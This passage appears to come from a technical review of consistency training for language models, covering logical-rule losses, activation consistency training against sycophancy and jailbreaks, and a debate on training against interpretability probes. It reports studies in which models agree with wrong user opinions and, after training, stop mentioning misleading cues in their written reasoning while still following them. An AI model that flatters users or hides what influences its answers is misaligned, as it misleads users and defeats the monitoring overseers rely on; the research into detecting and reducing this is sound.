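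Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 that an albatross is a bird and 0.6 that it can fly. For the rule "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly", the loss is about 0.45. The researchers mostly used a stricter version that also requires the albatross to be a bird. The probability that both statements are true is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the loss is about 0.62. With this version, the model can no longer reduce its loss by lowering the probability that an albatross is a bird.

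They trained on 1,072 facts about seven kinds of thing and tested on 12,636 facts about 85. For Macaw, a small question-answering model, they left out the training facts that appear only as conclusions of rules. The table gives F1 scores on the test facts.

| Training of Macaw | F1, conclusions | F1, all facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Answers corrected afterwards by a logic program | not given | 0.91 |
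| Ordinary training, without the conclusions | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Logical loss, without the conclusions | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary training, 10% of all training facts | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Logical loss, 10% of all training facts | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary training, 75% of all training facts | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Logical loss, 75% of all training facts | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The logical loss did very well on facts outside its training data. Ordinary training did poorly on them because about 90% of the facts were false and the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything. This comparison favours the logical loss because, when a premise is true, the strict version trains the model to treat the conclusion as true as well, in effect supplying the missing label. Ordinary training did about as well when it used only 10% of the training facts, chosen at random so that they included conclusions. A better control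 would have used the rules to work out the missing facts and added them to ordinary training.

Training on one rule could make the model worse at another. The next table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. "Implication" is how often the model accepts a rule's conclusion when the premise is true, and "negation" is how often it gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The average also includes three other consistency measures. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

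| Model | Facts (F1) | Implication | Negation | Average of six | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 52.3 |
| Prompted to reason in steps | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 52.3 |
| Untrained, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 44.9 |
| Ordinary training on facts | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 116.9 |
| Logical loss, negation only | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 62.2 |
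| Logical loss, implication only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 67.2 |
| Logical loss, both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 62.2 |

The model trained on implication alone got nearly all the facts right but gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. It had apparently learned to ignore the word "not". Training on both kinds of rule fixed this but made the model somewhat less accurate on the facts. Calanzone and colleagues write that their method doesn't harm fluency. It raised perplexity much less than ordinary training did, but still from 52.3 to 62.2.

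Some of the consistency carried over to other collections of facts. After training on broad classes from ConceptNet, such as dogs and cars, the model accepted 80% of the properties that subclasses should inherit, up from 41%. But its consistency on reversed rules ("if it is not a living thing, it is not an organism") dropped from 0.84 to 0.59. On EntailmentBank, which has longer chains of reasoning about science, the models trained on implication were more consistent than the original, while training on negation alone didn't help. Calanzone and colleagues suspect that transfer depends on the new facts being similar to those in training.

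### Ignoring an irrelevant opinion

Language models tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained models to process a question the same way whether or not the user adds an opinion. The background knowledge is that the user's opinion has no bearing on the correct answer. Their approach is close to consistency regularisation in its usual sense, except that they change the input by adding a sentence instead of cropping an image.

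They first tested whether hidden activations were a sensible target. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for a plain question, then copied them into the model while it processed the same question with a misleading opinion added. Without the copying, the model resisted the opinion 49% of the time. Copying at one middle layer raised this to 65%, and copying at every layer raised it to 86%. The copying stopped when the model began to write its answer, so the model could still draw on the opinion while answering.

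Activation consistency training teaches the model to produce such activations without the copying. The loss for a pair of prompts is:

loss = average of |activation with the opinion − original activation without it|²

The average covers every layer and each word fragment in the ending that both prompts share. Suppose a layer's two hidden values were (1, 2) for the plain question and are (1.5, 1) with the opinion. The loss is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, and training moves the second pair towards the first. The target comes from the model before training and stays fixed, so the model can't reduce the loss by changing how it processes the plain question. Irpan and colleagues weighted the term by only 0.0001, because even small changes to activations can alter a model's behaviour considerably. When they tried to match every word fragment and not just the shared ending, training went wrong.

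They compared this with training on outputs, in which the model learns to repeat the answer it gave to the plain question. They also compared it with preference training, which additionally pushes the model away from its sycophantic answer, and with training on answers written by an older model. They used four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on questions from some collections and testing on questions from another.

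The activation and output methods reduced sycophancy about equally well. Both also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary questions in some models, which is surprising for the activation method because it never trains on answers. Preference training worked extremely well on the smallest model and worst of all on Gemini, and training on old answers nearly always worked worse than training on fresh ones. The output method did better against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The misleading text may come last in those prompts, leaving the two versions of the prompt with only a very short shared ending for the activation loss to act on.

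A model could also learn to hide an influence that still affects its answers. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), two models wrote out their reasoning before answering questions that came with a misleading cue. After training with the output method, they mentioned the cue less often in cases where adding it changed their answer to the one it suggested. This makes the written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

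Chance might explain part of the drop. Imran and colleagues took one answer per prompt, so some answers would have changed by chance, and these make up a larger share of all changed answers once training has removed most of the cue's real effect. But chance can't explain all of the drop, because in one model, mentions of unfamiliar kinds of cue fell even though training didn't reduce the average effect of those cues.

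Their alternative matches only how often the model gives the suggested answer with and without the cue. If it does so 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without, an answer that follows the cue receives a reward of −(0.40 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.40) = −0.21, and any other answer receives 0.14. The reasoning can take any form. This method reduced the effect of unfamiliar cues at least as well as the output method. It also mostly preserved mentions of the cues, though one model mentioned the kind of cue used in training less often. The method needed 64 questions instead of about 2,000, but it sampled 128 answers for each version of every question.

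Imran and colleagues argue that activation consistency training could also teach a model to hide a cue, but they didn't test this. The risk is plausible but less direct, since the activation loss applies to the prompt and doesn't penalise mentioning the cue in the answer.

### When a reading becomes a training target

Activation consistency training doesn't require anyone to know what the activations mean. A more direct approach is to train a probe to detect an unwanted property and reward the model when the probe detects less of it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes using probes to reduce false claims in a model's text. One probe grades the model's corrections, another grades its retractions, and their scores serve as the reward. Checking every claim would be slow and expensive, whereas a trained probe runs quickly. In *intentional design*, the company presents interpretability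 as an alternative to the current "guess-and-check" way of training models.

The main objection is that a probe's reading stops being independent evidence of the property it measures once a model has been trained against that probe. Suppose a model makes 20 false claims and a probe flags 18 of them. After the training, the probe flags none. That count doesn't show whether the model has stopped making false claims or still makes all 20 with activations that the probe doesn't flag.

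A post on the forum LessWrong, *training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to…*, suggests that anyone who wants to train on a probe should be able to explain why the features the probe reads would be harder for training to change than the misbehaviour. The post predicts that almost nobody can. This test is useful because it depends on the probe and the task, and doesn't rule out every use of hidden activations in advance.

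*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* makes the opposing case in response to criticism of Goodfire. All training, including training on behaviour, puts pressure on some imperfect measure of what people want, and most people accept that. The author sees no fundamental reason to allow behaviour as a target but forbid hidden activations. Whether such training would help with advanced models is uncertain, but the author considers that a reason to do the research. The post also points out that the method would be hard to fit into the way companies now train their largest models.

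A commenter on the post replied that the distinction isn't arbitrary, because it is essential to keep a detector out of training. A company that trains only on behaviour can still use its probes as a check, but it needs some other check if it trains on the probes too. The defence of training on a probe also relies on a measure that the model hasn't trained on, so the two sides are closer than they first seem.

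*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) tries three ways to keep such a measure: training against several probes at once, holding some probes back, and training new probes afterwards. A held-back probe is only partly independent of the others. Probes trained for the same concept on the same activations may rely on similar directions, so a change that causes errors in one could cause errors in the rest. A new probe avoids this problem and can show whether the activations still contain the information, but needs new labelled examples from the trained model.

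*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* considers a different safeguard, in which the part of a system that holds its beliefs is separate from the part that the reward trains. A reward based on the beliefs then couldn't directly reshape them to look better. Current language models have no obvious division like this, because the same parameters both hold the beliefs and are trained by the reward.

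The dispute also applies to the knowledge penalties on concept readings. If a penalty trains a network's readings for "dog" and "animal" to agree, their agreement afterwards mainly shows that training worked. Testing whether the readings still track dogs and animals requires concept labels that training didn't use, or interventions on the activations. Contrast-consistent search avoids this particular problem by leaving the model unchanged. Irpan and colleagues avoided it by judging their models on answers to new questions instead of the distance between activations.

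Held-out measures are hardest to find where people would most like to use these methods. Burns and colleagues wanted to read truth from activations when people can't check the answer. There are then no known correct answers to hold out for testing, and a rule such as negation can't replace them, because false beliefs can satisfy it too if they are consistent.
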